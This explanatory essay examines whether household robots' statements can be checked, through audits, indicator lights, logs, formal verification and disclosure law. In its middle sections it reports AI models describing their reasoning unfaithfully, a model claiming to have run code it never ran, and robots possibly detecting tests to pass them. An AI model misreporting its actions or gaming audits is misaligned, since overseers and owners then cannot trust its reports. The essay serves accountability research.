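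Field studies offer limited evidence on this question. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, the field study mentioned earlier, van Maris and colleagues had older adults in two retirement villages meet a robot for eight sessions, during which it behaved either emotively or unemotively. Questionnaires about acceptance, attachment and perceptions of the interaction showed no clear difference between the two kinds of behaviour. Participants found the robot easier to use over time, but their attachment did not change noticeably. The study suggests that a mild pretence of emotion need not put people off over repeated meetings. But participants never discovered that the robot had told them a consequential lie, so the study does not show how they would react to such a discovery.

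In longer studies, some people stop using the robot, which can distort measures of trust. In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), de Graaf and colleagues placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months and asked those who refused or stopped using them why. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use at first, and useful later on. Studies of trust especially need answers from people who stop using a robot because they distrust it. If researchers survey only those who still use it after six months, average trust could rise simply because the sceptics have left.

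Neither study compared an honest household robot with a deceptive one over months. Such a comparison would need to measure trust in the robot's skill and trust in its honesty separately, both before and long after people learned of the deception. It would also need to keep surveying people who had stopped using the robot. The main obstacle is ethical. Researchers can hardly deceive families in their own homes for half a year about something that matters to them, and asking for consent first would alert the families to possible lies.

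Researchers could study how discovered deception changes trust, without deceiving anyone themselves, by following households that already own robots from several makers. If one maker turned out to have misled its customers, researchers could compare how trust changed among those customers and among other makers' customers. They would need to have asked about trust before the deception became public.

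## Can a robot's truthfulness be checked?

Ruth asks her robot whether it is filming, and it answers, "My camera is off." An honest robot with its camera off would say this, but so would a robot that was secretly filming her, so the answer doesn't help her tell which kind she owns. To tell them apart, she needs evidence that is more likely to come from one than from the other.

Suppose Ruth is 80% sure that her robot is honest, and an independent audit is available that 99% of honest robots and 20% of dishonest ones pass. Imagine 1,000 robots like hers, of which 800 are honest:

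| What Ruth learns | Honest robots | Dishonest robots | Chance that hers is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| It says "My camera is off" | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| It passes the audit | 792 | 40 | 95% |
| It fails the audit | 8 | 160 | 5% |

Bayes' rule gives the same result. It multiplies the odds that the robot is honest by how much more likely the evidence is from an honest robot than from a dishonest one. Ruth starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the robot is honest. A pass is 4.95 times more likely from an honest robot (99% divided by 20%), so it raises the odds to about 20 to 1. A failure is 80 times more likely from a dishonest robot, so it lowers them to 1 to 20. The robot's own statement is equally likely from either kind of robot, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

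These figures rest on several assumptions:

- Every robot is either honest or dishonest about its camera, and Ruth asks at a time when an honest robot would have it off.
- Her 80% is a sensible starting point. If she had begun at 50%, a pass would have brought her only to 83%.
- The pass rates are right, which is hard to establish because no maker labels its robots dishonest. Auditors could estimate them by rigging some robots to deceive and counting how many get through.
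- The audit covered Ruth's robot or an identical one, and nobody has changed it since.

A second audit would raise the 95% to 99% if it were independent of the first. If it repeated the same tests, the 40 dishonest robots that passed might pass again, in which case Ruth would learn nothing new.

A robot's statement can be stronger evidence if lying is penalized. If the threat of fines led half the dishonest robots to refuse to answer, hearing "My camera is off" would raise Ruth's confidence in that statement to 89%.

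### Shutters and lights

A sliding cover over the lens is the simplest check, because Ruth can see whether it is closed and no software can film through it. A designer could build the cover into the robot's eyelids, so that closed eyes meant it couldn't see. But the cover leaves the microphone working, and the check works only if Ruth knows about every camera. A robot that steers by camera also can't work with the lens covered, so the cover will be open for much of the day.

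When the lens is uncovered, a light can show whether the camera is running. If software controls the light, an unlit light is another statement by the robot that could be false. A hard-wired light is powered by the same current as the camera, so the camera can't run while the light is off.

Whether a camera's indicator light can be trusted depends on how it is wired. In 2013, Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway of Johns Hopkins University made the webcams in some older Apple computers film with the light off. Apple had connected the light to a signal that was supposed to put the camera on standby, and the researchers reprogrammed the camera to ignore that signal. Ruth can't see how her robot's light is wired without opening the robot, so she has to rely on an engineer who has looked.

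For care robots, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend mute controls and visible indicators of what the robot senses and who can access the data. An engineer can build the sensing indicator into the hardware, but access depends on computers elsewhere, so the robot can only report the information its maker supplies. They also favour processing data on the robot, which leaves less to check.

### Watching the network

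Anything a robot sends over Ruth's Wi-Fi passes through her router, where a technician can record it. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an article from the Czech robotics institute CIIRC, advises organisations that buy humanoids to record the robot's traffic from the first start-up, list every service it runs, establish what normal traffic looks like and then allow only approved connections.

Encryption usually hides the content, but the technician can still see when, where and how much data the robot sends. Live video takes hundreds of thousands of bits per second or more, so a robot that sends a few kilobytes an hour is not streaming it. But it could be storing footage to send later, or using a mobile connection that bypasses the router. Even a very small message can reveal private information, such as "Nobody home until six", which takes only 21 characters.

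Few households could do any of this themselves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that older people often have low digital literacy. For someone like Nora, a consumer group or public body would have to run the test on her model of robot and publish the result.

### What a Unitree humanoid sent

Researchers have run such a test on the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. It is not mainly a household product. Universities, research institutions and individual developers accounted for 74% of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2025, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), which summarises a Tech Times report.

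On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded ten minutes of what a G1 sent to outside servers. The traffic was encrypted, so they captured the data inside the robot just before encryption. Every five minutes, without notifying its operator, the robot sent a message of about 4.5 kilobytes. It contained:

- the condition of the battery
- the robot's orientation, and the torque and temperature of every joint
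- which modules were switched on, including those for motion, voice and perception
- how heavily the robot was using its processor, memory and storage.

The team could not confirm that the G1 sent sound or pictures to these servers. It did find that the microphones recorded continuously without any indicator, and that audio and video circulated unencrypted on the local network, where another device could pick them up. The abstract of *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted, but it is safer to claim only what the team confirmed.

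One such message every five minutes averages about 120 bits per second, but the team reports roughly a million bits per second on the main connection. The higher figure could be a brief peak, or the robot could also have been sending something else. The ten-minute recording, enough for two or three messages, is too short to tell which.

Unitree replied on 29 September that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only if the user authorises it, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). It said that connected robots send basic data, such as the serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the company also promised better permission management to avoid misunderstandings, and said it collects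 no private or sensitive data without authorisation. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, by contrast, describe the servers as Chinese infrastructure.

The two accounts of what the robot sent differ less than they seem to, since battery readings and joint temperatures could count as "health status". The disagreement is largely about consent. An owner who connects her robot to get software updates has not obviously agreed to have it send a report every five minutes. The data may not be harmless either. CIIRC points out that motion data collected over a long period can reveal routines and, indirectly, the layout of rooms.

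CIIRC also cautions that the public evidence comes mainly from these two studies, both involving the security company Alias Robotics, and that nobody has replicated the findings at scale across software versions. Humanoid Guide likewise found that the Tech Times report mentioned no independent audit that had resolved the dispute.

Unitree had faced an earlier complaint about a backdoor in an older robot, the four-legged Go1. In Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), the company said that its newer models were unaffected. It also denied hiding the remote-access service responsible. According to TechBullion, Unitree argued that any customer could log in with the default password and find the files. That addresses the charge of active concealment, but it doesn't amount to disclosure, because few owners would search a robot's file directory for a service they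 had no reason to suspect.

### Logs that show tampering

Network traffic shows what data left the house, but checking whether the robot told the truth to someone inside requires knowing what its records showed when it spoke. Suppose the robot tells Ruth at eleven at night that the back door is locked. If a log holds both that statement and the lock sensor's reading at the time, an investigator can tell whether the robot misreported the reading or the sensor was broken.

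The maker might want to alter the log after a burglary. The robot can make such changes detectable by adding to each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. Changing Tuesday's entry then changes every code that follows. If Ruth's phone keeps a copy of the latest code, nobody can rewrite the earlier entries without creating a mismatch with that copy.

The codes prove only that nobody changed the entries afterwards. The robot may still have written a false entry or left one out, so it is safer for the log to take readings directly from the sensors than from the program that talks to Ruth.

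The best-known proposal for such a recorder is Winfield and Jirotka's "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) explains that it would also record the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, the part that applies its ethical rules, so that an investigator could find out why it made a wrong decision. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for a device or software module that securely records a social robot's sensor data, movements and control decisions.

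The black box is meant for accidents, which people usually notice at once, but a lie may stay hidden for months. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a recorder with limited storage that overwrites older records. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and some car recorders keep only 30 seconds. If Nora's daughter asks on Sunday what the robot told her mother on Thursday, the recorder may have already overwritten the conversation.

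Keeping everything for longer would make the black box another recording device in Nora's bedroom. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* leaves open what the black box should store, for how long and how to protect privacy. For checking honesty, the black box could keep the robot's statements and the few readings each one depended on, and delete the raw video.

### Independent audits

An auditor can combine these methods by tracing the light's wiring, recording the traffic and comparing the logs with what happened. She can also set traps, such as leaving a door unlocked and asking the robot about it.

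A trap works only if the robot can't recognise it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and a robot could stop filming whenever it detected that it was in a laboratory. If 99% of dishonest robots passed this way, a pass would leave Ruth's confidence in the robot unchanged at 80%. Testers should therefore run some tests in ordinary homes without warning the maker.

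Even if a robot deserves to pass an audit, the result applies only to the version the auditor examined. Makers update robots over the internet, and intruders can change them too. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Makris says an attacker could install a program that sends out data and blocks new software without the user knowing. The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026) mentions a finding from early 2026 that a researcher could access camera feeds, microphone audio and floor plans from thousands of household robots. Such a robot could truthfully tell its owner that its maker is not watching, even while a stranger is watching through its camera.

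One remedy is attestation, in which a secure chip in the robot signs a message identifying the software the robot is running. Ruth's phone can then check whether this is the version that passed. *ARC* (2026), which proposes its own certification scheme, reviews projects at the IEEE, an engineering body that writes technical standards. It concludes that none yet offers a certifiable assessment, backed by this kind of cryptographic proof, of the cognitive capabilities of robots in use. *ARC* also notes that the international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, deals with physical safety.

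### Proving that a robot follows a rule

An audit samples a robot's behaviour, so it can miss a lie the robot tells only in rare circumstances. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a set of rules can never lead to a forbidden result.

Suppose a small program decides what the robot says about its camera, using four facts: whether the camera has power, whether privacy mode is on, whether a remote operator is connected and whether someone has asked. Each fact is either true or false, so there are 16 combinations. A verification tool called a model checker can explore all of them and every allowed step between them. It either proves that the robot never says "My camera is off" while the camera has power in any conversation the model covers, or produces a sequence of steps that leads to the robot doing so. This might happen, for example, if an operator can connect while the robot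 is answering.

The proof applies to the model, not directly to the robot. If the power reading is wrong, or the engineers left a second camera out of the model, the robot can follow its rules perfectly and still say something false. It can also mislead Ruth with a true statement, and "never mislead Ruth" is much harder to write as a mathematical condition than "never say the camera is off when it has power".

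Engineers cannot check every answer a large language model might give, as they can check these 16 combinations. A designer can limit the problem by letting the language model chat freely but sending every question about the camera to the small, verified program. The robot would then have to recognise that "Can you see me?" and "Is anyone there?" are questions about the camera.

### Levels of transparency

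A buyer who wants to compare robots also needs a common measure. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes IEEE 7001, which became a full standard in 2021, as a set of measurable, testable levels of transparency for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in lawsuits and official proceedings. An assessor can use the levels to judge an existing robot, and a care home can use them to specify what it wants before anyone builds one.

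The levels run from 0 (no transparency) to 5. The table outlines the levels for users. In the example, a care robot has not brought Nora her evening tablet, and her daughter wants to know why.

| Level | What users get | In Nora's case | How her daughter could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The robot does not bring the tablet and offers no explanation | She can only count the tablets |
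| 1 | Accessible information on how the robot works, with example situations | The manual explains that the robot holds back a tablet if its records show that Nora has taken one | Compare the manual with what the robot does |
| 2 | Interactive training | She practises with a simulated robot that finds the pillbox already open | See whether the real robot acts like the simulated one |
| 3 | An explanation, on request, of what the robot has just done | "I didn't bring it because the pillbox was opened at six" | Look up the pillbox's own record |
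| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | "If she refused the tablet, I would ask again and then call you" | Stage a refusal |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user | A short sentence for Nora and a fuller account for her daughter | Check that the two agree with each other and with the log |

The assessor rates each group separately, so a robot could reach level 4 for users and level 0 for a visiting neighbour. A single rating for users can also hide differences among them. Nora's daughter may find the robot's explanations clear, while Nora can't remember that she is allowed to ask for them.

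At a higher level, users get more explanation but no more proof that it is true. Under the standard, the information should be honest, but if a tester asks the robot for a reason and gets a fluent answer, she has shown only that it gives reasons. She still has to check the answer against the log or the pillbox.

### Why a robot's own account is not a log

A language model is an obvious choice for answering "Why did you do that?" because it can reply in plain language however the question is worded. It composes its answer when someone asks, drawing on the conversation, its training and any records the maker has given it, whereas a log entry is made at the time of the event by a process that does nothing else.

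A language model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong even for simple arithmetic. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal activity of one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which did not match what had happened inside the model.

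Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like a log of how they reached the answer. In 2025, Anthropic slipped hints into questions to test whether this reasoning includes what influenced the answer. When the models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

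Models have also produced reports of actions they never took. Transluce, a research organisation, found in 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often generated claims to have run computer code when it had no tool for doing so. One response described using a laptop. A home robot could likewise say "I checked the back door" without having checked it, by generating what a helpful housekeeper would say after being asked to check.

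None of these tests involved a robot, and the companies have since released newer models, which may describe themselves more accurately. A maker that wants owners to rely on its robot's explanations should compare a large sample of them with the robot's logs and publish how often the two don't match.

It can also make the explanations depend less on the model. Before the robot says it checked the door, a separate program can look for an entry showing that the robot went there and read the lock. If there is none, the robot should say it has no record of checking. The language model can still choose the wording, as long as Ruth can open the entry that supports the sentence.

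### Does checking change trust?

Few, if any, experiments on robots have tested whether verified honesty earns more trust than claimed honesty. In the studies of disclosure, participants mostly could not check what a robot told them. The transparency scale by Angelopoulos and colleagues can't be used to answer that question, because its 26 items measure only how understandable, explainable and predictable a robot's behaviour seems.

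An experiment could separate the two by giving every participant a robot that says its camera is off. Some participants would have only the robot's statement, some would also see an auditor's certificate, and some could inspect a log or close a shutter themselves. Another group would see an official-looking seal that certified nothing. In each group, the statement would be true for half the robots and false for the rest. The researchers would record no footage and would debrief everyone afterwards.

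If the empty seal raised trust as much as the real certificate, people would be responding to the appearance of verification. A useful check would raise trust in the honest robots and lower it in the others. The researchers could record what people do as well as what they report, for example whether they turn the robot to face the wall before a private phone call.

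## What does the law require a robot to disclose?

Few owners will read their robot's logs or pay for an audit, so most depend on the law to require manufacturers to tell them the truth. Ruth's humanoid is a good test case because it talks using a language model, it records what it sees, and Sam sometimes operates it remotely. Ruth and her guests might want the law to ensure that they know they are dealing with a machine, that it is recording and when a person has taken control, and that what it tells them is true. The law does not guarantee all of this in the European Union, China or the United States.

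### The EU's duty to say that it is AI

On the first point, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they are clearly informed, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The duty covers anyone who interacts with the system, so it protects Tom as well as Ruth. A provider that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not this duty.

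The duty doesn't apply when the fact is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. A humanoid with a plastic face and lights for ears probably meets that test for Tom. Nora is less observant than that person, but under the Act's preamble, providers should take age and disability into account if they intend the system for people who are vulnerable because of either. So a care robot's maker can't assume that every user will find it obvious that the robot is a machine.

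Some robots fall outside the duty. The Act defines an AI system as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, so a vacuum that plays a recorded sentence when its bin is full may not qualify as one.

The larger problem is that Article 50 requires the provider to reveal an AI system that people might take for a person, but does not require anyone to reveal a person whom they might take for an AI system. Suppose the robot tells Tom at noon that it is an AI assistant, and at four Sam starts speaking through it in the same voice. The robot's earlier statement is now misleading, but Article 50 does not oblige anyone to correct it.

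The Act requires disclosure of what a robot can detect in one case. Anyone who uses a system that infers emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data must inform the people exposed to it. A care home with such a robot would have to tell its residents. Ruth would not have to tell Tom, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

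Article 5, in force since 2 February 2025, comes closer to a rule against deception. It bans an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision;
- she makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made;
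- this causes significant harm to her or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a similarly harmful way. The maximum fine for breaking either ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the lies a domestic robot might tell. If a vacuum invents allergens to sell its owner a €30 cartridge, the lie changes what she buys, but losing €30 is hardly significant harm. If a companion robot persuaded Nora to stop taking her heart medicine or to hand over her savings, the ban would probably apply. The EU's older law on unfair commercial practices is more useful for the cartridge, because it prohibits traders from misleading consumers in ways likely to affect what they buy and doesn't require serious harm. But that law concerns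 decisions about products, so if a robot falsely tells Ruth that it locked the back door, neither law clearly applies.

### Cameras under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, governs the personal data a robot records. Whoever decides why and how to collect the data must identify themselves to the people concerned and tell them what the data is for, who will receive it and how long it will be kept. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of turnover.

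The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, so Ruth can probably film her own living room for her own purposes without giving Tom a formal notice. But in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that a Czech man could not rely on this exemption for a security camera that also covered the street. A robot that takes out the rubbish with its camera running could raise the same problem.

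The maker can't use Ruth's exemption for footage it collects for itself. If it keeps pictures of Tom to train its models, it has to inform him, and its contract with Ruth can't justify keeping them, because he is not a party to it. In December 2025, in a case about body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm, the court decided that a company that films people collects data directly from them, so it must inform them at the time. The most important facts can go on a sign, with the rest somewhere easy to find. A camera on a robot that moves around a house is fairly similar to one worn by an inspector, so a privacy policy in Ruth's app seems insufficient for Tom.

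The regulation is harder to apply to Sam. The maker has to state its purposes for processing data, which should include remote help with chores. But in 2023 the court held that a company's own employees do not count as "recipients" of data when they handle it on the company's instructions. The maker might therefore satisfy the regulation by describing remote help in general terms. Tom would then learn that the company processes video, but not that Sam is about to look round the room, which is what he wanted to know.

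### China's rules on human-like AI

China has written more rules specifically for robots, but those already binding cover human-like AI services in general and took effect on 15 July 2026. According to GeekWeek (2026), a Polish technology site, providers must remind users that they are talking to a program. Providers may not offer virtual partners to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any AI tool that talks like a person.

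Whether these rules apply to a robot depends on what it does. GeekWeek says they cover apps designed as virtual friends or partners, and large language models that imitate human communication. CNews reported that the December 2025 draft applied to products and services that imitate human thinking and communication and engage people emotionally, through text, images, sound, video or other means. That description doesn't exclude machines with bodies, so the rules probably cover a robot that asks a user about her day and remembers the answer, but probably not one that only reports that it has emptied the dishwasher.

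The draft also prohibited providers from using misleading information to induce users to make unreasonable decisions. It relied mainly on existing laws for penalties. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators could warn a provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry published guidelines for research on intelligent robots. Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* lists the main demands. Each robot should carry a prominent mark that identifies it as a robot. It should not conceal that it isn't human, or imitate a human identity so closely that it misleads people. Developers of companion robots should give users a way to end the relationship, and should not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment. This last demand addresses the motive behind many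 feigned feelings, which labelling a robot would not remove.

Gao Xuesong, a researcher quoted in Science and Technology Daily (2026), says the mark is there because people have to know that they are facing a robot before they can decide for themselves how to deal with it. The same reasoning applies to Sam, because Tom can't decide how to behave in front of a stranger unless he knows that the stranger is there. The guidelines do say developers should build in ways for a person to take control of a robot, but as a safeguard against the machine. The accounts of the guidelines mention no duty to tell bystanders when someone takes over.

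ITHome's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* adds that developers should describe their results accurately and promptly correct misleading statements. This duty of honesty covers what researchers say about robots, not what robots say to the people who live with them. The guidelines are also voluntary in practice. People's Daily (2026) reports that the committee issued them as a reference for researchers and institutions, and mentions no penalty.

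### The proposed standard for humanoids

Two days later, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. The proposal had not reached the drafting stage, although several news reports called it a set of draft rules. MIIT's notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to approve nine projects to write or revise standards. It names only the one on electrical safety and refers readers to an attached plan for the others. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) gives 18 months for writing the ethics standard. If the ministry approves the project promptly, the text should be ready around the middle of 2028.

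Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, summarised what the standard is meant to contain. Much of it concerns data: informed consent, automatic protection in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data, limits on how long data is kept, and permanent erasure when the owner scraps the robot. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance, and could switch off the robot's emotional mode with one touch. The standard would also limit "excessive" emotional companionship and forbid robots from inducing dependence.

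Reports differ on how often a robot would have to identify itself. ABC Color says it would do so when someone switches it on. Eastern Eye (2026) reports an announcement at every start-up, with periodic reminders afterwards. Global Times says robots would identify themselves for as long as they are on. Xinhua's Chinese phrase is 开机持续提示机器人身份, roughly "once switched on, continuously indicate robot identity". This supports Global Times, because 持续 means "continuously" and the phrase doesn't mention intervals.

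The verb in the draft, 提示, can mean "indicate" as well as "remind", so a permanent sign or light might be enough, without the robot repeatedly saying that it is a robot. That would be better, since few families would tolerate constant spoken reminders. The drafters still have to settle the question, and the final wording may differ.

A continuous sign like this could even make a hidden operator harder to notice. The word "robot" is still true of the machine while Sam is watching through its cameras, but Tom may infer from the sign that no person is present. Xinhua's summary mentions neither remote operators nor false statements to users. The other eight standards might cover some of this, since they include ones on sensitive personal data and data recording (Stan, 2026, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*). A rule on recording could require the robot to log each remote session.

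Robot makers, including UBTech, AgiBot and Unitree, are helping to write the ethics standard. Unitree's G1 humanoid sent status reports without notifying its operator. The makers know what their machines can do, which helps with technical rules. But they also have an interest in a standard that requires a label and is vague about data traffic, so independent engineers should contribute too.

If the standard becomes mandatory, it will be enforceable in a way the guidelines are not, because Chinese law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that fail a mandatory standard. HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* reports the ministry's claim that no foreign government or international organisation has set a similar standard. That may be right for ethics standards specific to humanoids, but the EU's duty to disclose AI already binds companies and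 is not limited to humanoids.

MIIT is also preparing identity codes for robots, and ITHome reports that draft rules of 6 November would extend them from humanoids to all robots. Each code would identify the manufacturer, the product and the individual machine. Like the register that the British group behind the EPSRC principles wanted in 2010, the codes would let an investigator trace a robot's maker but not whoever was operating it at the time.

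### The American ban on deceptive practices

The United States has no federal law that requires a robot to identify itself. It relies instead on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has banned deceptive commercial practices since 1938. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company did not mean to deceive them. This test applies to any product, including physical robots.

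It also covers conduct, so a robot that turns its eyes away while it films could count as a misleading practice. It is less clear when silence is deceptive. In a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel over their drivers, the FTC distinguished half-truths and silences that create a false impression from "pure omissions", where the seller has said nothing. It decided that the manufacturer's silence was unfair but not deceptive. A maker that never mentions its robot's camera might argue that this is also a pure omission. Ruth could answer that the robot's role as a housekeeper creates a false impression. Rosero and colleagues favoured that explanation for their readers' verdict on the secretly filming robot.

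In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of giving employees and contractors access to customers' private videos. One employee had watched thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million, which went towards refunds. A robot company that let its operators look freely around customers' homes could expect a similar case.

But the FTC acts after the event and chooses which cases to bring, and Ruth can't sue under Section 5 herself. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach. It obtains an order, and the company faces fines only if it violates that order. Those fines can exceed $50,000 per violation. Section 5 covers only commerce, so it does not apply if Ruth tells her robot to assure Tom that its camera is off.

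### California's laws on bots and companions

California's law on bots, in force since July 2019, does not cover a talking robot in a living room, because it defines a bot as an "automated online account" and "online" as on a public-facing website or application. The law also covers only people who use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. If a robot vacuum's maker sold cartridges through an automated account posing as a satisfied customer, the law would apply to the account but not to the vacuum.

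The state's law on companion chatbots, in force since 1 January 2026, applies more broadly. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. The definition doesn't mention a screen or a website. The law exempts stand-alone voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. That exemption would hardly be needed if the law excluded physical devices, so the law probably covers sociable robots.

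The company that offers the chatbot must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this and, by default, repeat the reminder at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual losses. The law adds little for Ruth, because no reasonable person would mistake her humanoid for a human. It could matter for Ella if a visitor counts as a user and the company knows that a child is using the robot.

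New York has gone further with adults. Since November 2025, it has required providers of AI companions to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and every three hours while it continues. The penalty can reach $15,000 a day. A maker that automated this reminder would have to prevent it from playing while Sam was talking, because it would then be false.

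California's older privacy law may protect Tom better. Since 1967, it has been a crime there to record or electronically eavesdrop on a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone taking part. Offenders risk fines and jail, and the people they overhear can sue for $5,000 per violation. If Sam listens through the robot while Tom tells Ruth about his divorce, the company may have broken this law even if it saved nothing. But the law covers only conversations, so it wouldn't help if Sam just watched Tom.

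### What the rules cover

The table shows how these laws would apply to Ruth's robot if she lived in each place. Entries that use China's proposed standard are marked, because it is not yet binding.

| What people want to know | EU | China | California, with federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a machine | Provider must tell anyone who deals with it, unless obvious | Providers of human-like services must remind users; proposed for all humanoids while switched on | Companion provider must tell users who might be misled, and known minors |
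| It is recording | Maker must inform the people whose data it collects | General privacy law requires notice; proposal adds automatic protection in private settings | Everyone must consent to recording of confidential conversations; maker must not mislead buyers about cameras |
| A person has taken control | Only through general information about data use | No specific rule found in the guidelines or the summary of the proposal | Only if someone overhears a confidential conversation, or the company misleads consumers |
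| What it says is true | Banned if it misleads buyers, or manipulates people into significant harm | General consumer law covers fraud by sellers | Banned if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions |

Disclosure laws focus most on telling people that they are dealing with a machine, although this is the fact people can most easily see for themselves. This is partly because lawmakers were thinking of chatbots, which people can mistake for humans. With robots, people more often fail to notice that a human is involved. Rules on recording are older and stronger, but they mostly regulate what companies do with data. None of the recording rules discussed here specifically requires a light that visitors can see or any sign that the camera is off.

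The law regulates false statements about everyday matters the least. If the robot tells Ruth that it locked the door, and it didn't, she may have a claim over a defective product. She has much less legal recourse if nothing was stolen, even if the robot said it to avoid a complaint. The same is true between people. A housekeeper who lies about a broken vase may lose her job, but the lie itself is usually not illegal.

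### Should robots have a legal duty of honesty?

That comparison is a good argument against a specific duty. Legal systems punish fraud, perjury and false advertising because of the harm they do, and leave ordinary lies to reputation and conscience. If Ruth's human housekeeper has no legal duty to be honest about the vase, it may seem odd to impose one on a machine. General laws also stay useful longer than specific ones. The FTC can apply a rule from 1938 to a humanoid, while California's bot law, less than ten years old, doesn't cover one because it applies only to bots that interact with people "online".

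A broad duty would also be hard to apply to a language model, which will sometimes say false things that nobody intended. A court would have to use the robot's records to separate lies from errors. A maker that faced a fine for every false sentence might stop the robot from talking about anything useful, or attach a disclaimer to each answer. The duty could also forbid a reply to Nora about her husband that a carer had approved. It might be unconstitutional in the United States, too. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals, because even false speech has some protection. Misleading commercial speech has no such protection, so a narrow rule for companies would be legally safer than a ban on all robot falsehoods.

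The argument for a duty to disclose is that a robot lacks a human housekeeper's guilt, her fear of losing her job, and a face that Ruth can read. Its maker may gain from its lies. It can also send video of the bedroom to another continent while it dusts, which the housekeeper can't do. General laws respond to harm that someone has noticed, but successful concealment prevents people from noticing, so Tom is unlikely to complain about an operator he never knew was there.

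Those arguments support a duty of honesty about the robot itself much better than a duty about everything it says. A law could forbid a robot to give false answers or signals about whether it is a machine, is recording or has a person controlling it, and require it to announce an operator to everyone in view. A court could rely on records of the camera's power supply and the operator's login, without having to work out what a language model "believed". The maker would be responsible for false signals built into the product, and Ruth for any she ordered it to give. The law would not cover conversation about the French Revolution or about Nora's husband.

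This duty would still need exceptions. A daughter who suspects abuse may use the robot to film a carer secretly. If the carer asks whether the camera is on, an honest "yes" would end the investigation, and a refusal to answer would probably do the same. A lawmaker could allow the robot to answer falsely with a court's permission, or for a few days on the daughter's own responsibility. But the robot's maker should not be able to use the exception, because it could then describe almost any hidden recording as a security measure.
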